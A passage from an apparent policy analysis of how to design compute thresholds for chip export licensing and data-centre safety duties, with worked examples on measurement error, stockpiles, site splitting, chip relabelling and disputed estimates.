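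The restriction returns at 240,000 instead of 300,000 because, with a single level, small errors in the data could switch the rule on and off. Suppose the rival's true output is steady at about 300,000 a year and the quarterly estimates are 305,000, 295,000, 303,000 and 297,000. With one level, exporters would gain or lose their licences every quarter, whereas with two, licensing would start at the first estimate and continue. The gap has to be larger than the usual error. If estimates are normally within 10 percent, a true output of 300,000 gives estimates from 270,000 to 330,000, all above 240,000.

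This stability has two drawbacks. A rival whose output falls to 250,000 keeps its access, even though that output would be too low to gain access in the first place. A four-quarter total also reacts slowly. In the table, the slump begins in quarter 6 but licensing continues until the end of quarter 9. BIS could shorten the delay by freezing new licences after the first low total and cancelling existing ones only after the second.

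The quarterly floor of 60,000 chips makes the milestone harder to pass with a stockpile. Without it, a rival could ship 270,000 stored chips in one quarter and make 10,000 in each of the other three. But a plant that makes exactly 60,000 a quarter can still reach 300,000 by adding 60,000 stored chips once. Its total then settles at 240,000, which never brings the restriction back because the total would have to fall below 240,000. The rule therefore needs a separate clause that excludes stored chips.

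Using the lower of two estimates sets a slightly higher bar than it seems to. If the rival's true total is exactly 300,000 and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, both will be at or above 300,000 only 25 percent of the time. If the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of about 10 percent, the rival would need a true total of around 317,000 for an even chance of passing. That is a reasonable precaution when a mistaken sale does lasting harm, but whoever writes the milestone should choose it knowingly.

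### A tightening milestone in three steps

A tightening rule can start much earlier if its first duties are light, because a needless form does little harm under the error-cost rule. A weak wording would be "operators of large data centres must register and take appropriate precautions". In this invented alternative, the duties grow as the site does:

| Step | What triggers it | What the owner must do |
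|---|---|---|
| Notice | The owner announces a site of 50 MW or more of IT power, buys land for it or signs a power contract, whichever comes first | Within 30 days, report the location, owners, planned power and expected customers, then update the report every quarter |
| Inspection | Physical work begins | Give inspectors access to the site, its design documents and its chip delivery records |
| Full duties | The owner is about to power chips that would bring the running total to 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | Before switching them on, have security, monitoring and an approved safety plan in place |

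The CHIPS rules already contain something like the first step. According to NIST, recipients must notify the Commerce secretary of any planned significant transaction that may expand chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. In the data-centre version, land purchases and power contracts also trigger notice, so an owner can't avoid it by keeping its plans quiet.

The unit changes between the steps because an owner announcing a site usually knows how much power it wants but may not have chosen the chips. By the time it is ready to switch the chips on, it knows exactly which ones it has, and a count of H100-equivalents is a better guide than power to what they can do.

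The timing has to work for builders as fast as xAI, whose first Memphis cluster took 122 days. With notice due by day 30, inspectors would have had about three months before the chips ran. A 60-day review of the safety plan would fit in that time, but a six-month review would force a project like that to stand idle and give the owner a strong reason to fight the rule or ignore it.

A partly running campus might have five buildings, each designed for 100 MW and 80,000 H100-equivalents, with one running, two under construction and two only announced. The running building counts in full, at 80,000. The two under construction are open to inspection, and the owner only has to give notice of the two announced.

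The site is still below the level for full duties, but switching on a second building would take it to 160,000 H100-equivalents, so the owner must first meet the full duties for both buildings. It could instead put only 15,000 in the second building and stay below the level, at 95,000. The rule allows this because it is about how much compute is available to use. The owner might also fill the second building and claim that most of its chips are off. To prevent this, a chip should count as running once it has a power and network connection, unless inspectors have sealed the supply.

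Some rules need a single total, for example to decide how many inspectors a region should have. Rule writers can get one by multiplying the unfinished parts by probability weights. With invented weights of 0.7 for construction and 0.2 for announcements, this campus has a weighted total of 80,000 + 112,000 + 32,000 = 224,000 H100-equivalents. That total would be a poor basis for full duties because it mixes chips that could train a model now with chips that nobody has ordered.

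### Splitting, relabelling and disputed numbers

The two kinds of rule often need to treat the same gap in opposite ways, because whoever gains from a low count under one gains from a high count under the other.

| Problem | Loosening milestone | Tightening milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and double counting | Count each chip once, at its final customer | Add up sites with the same controlling owner, main funder or shared workload |
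| Relabelling | Test the chips' speed and memory | Use power and chip ratings, whatever the owner calls the site |
| Stockpiled chips | Leave out chips made before the counting period and those with foreign dies or memory | Include chips in storage once they could be connected |
| Missing data | Count the quarter as zero | Count the building as full |
| Disputed estimates | Use the lower total | Use the higher total until the owner disproves it |

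An owner could avoid the 50 MW notice by building three 40 MW data centres on the same road under three company names. The CHIPS limit on foreign expansion partly addresses this by covering the recipient and "members of the affiliated group" for ten years, according to eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*. A test based only on ownership would still miss a cooperating company with separate shareholders, so the table adds funding and shared workloads. The funding criterion would also catch some unrelated customers of the same bank, so the owner needs a way to show that its sites are separate.

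Owners can use new names to hide expansion as well as ownership. NIST kept a separate limit on "significant renovations" because recipients could otherwise enlarge an old plant instead of building a new one. A data centre owner could do the equivalent by replacing the chips in a finished building with much faster ones. The site would use the same power and might need no construction, but its compute could triple. The tightening rule covers this because its last step counts H100-equivalents and applies whenever the owner is about to switch chips on.

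For a milestone that loosens a rule, stored chips are weak evidence of what the rival can keep making. For a milestone that tightens a rule, stored chips could be running within days, so inspectors need to know about a warehouse full of them beside a nearly finished building. Inspectors don't have to treat those chips as running, but the owner should have the full duties in place before moving them.

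Counting missing data as zero stops a rival from passing the loosening milestone by withholding data from a bad quarter. It also lets a rival keep the US restriction in place by publishing nothing, perhaps to protect its own chipmakers. That does little extra harm, because a government that wants to keep foreign chips out can block them at its own border. A more practical danger is that one of the two estimating teams loses its funding. The rule should name a replacement in advance, or a budget cut could bring the restriction back.

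When estimates differ, the panel has to know whether they differ on how many chips were shipped or only on when. Suppose one team estimates 65,000, 95,000, 80,000 and 70,000 for the four quarters, and a second team estimates 95,000, 65,000, 70,000 and 80,000. Both totals are 310,000 and no quarter is below 60,000, so the milestone is met on either estimate. If the panel took the lower number for each quarter, it would get 270,000 and fail the rival because the teams disagreed about shipping dates. The rule should require the panel to compare the totals and then check the floor in each estimate separately.

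The owner of a data centre can usually settle a dispute about its computing capacity itself. If outsiders estimate that a site is about to run 110,000 H100-equivalents and the owner says 90,000, the full duties apply until the owner supplies serial numbers and lets an inspector check a random sample.
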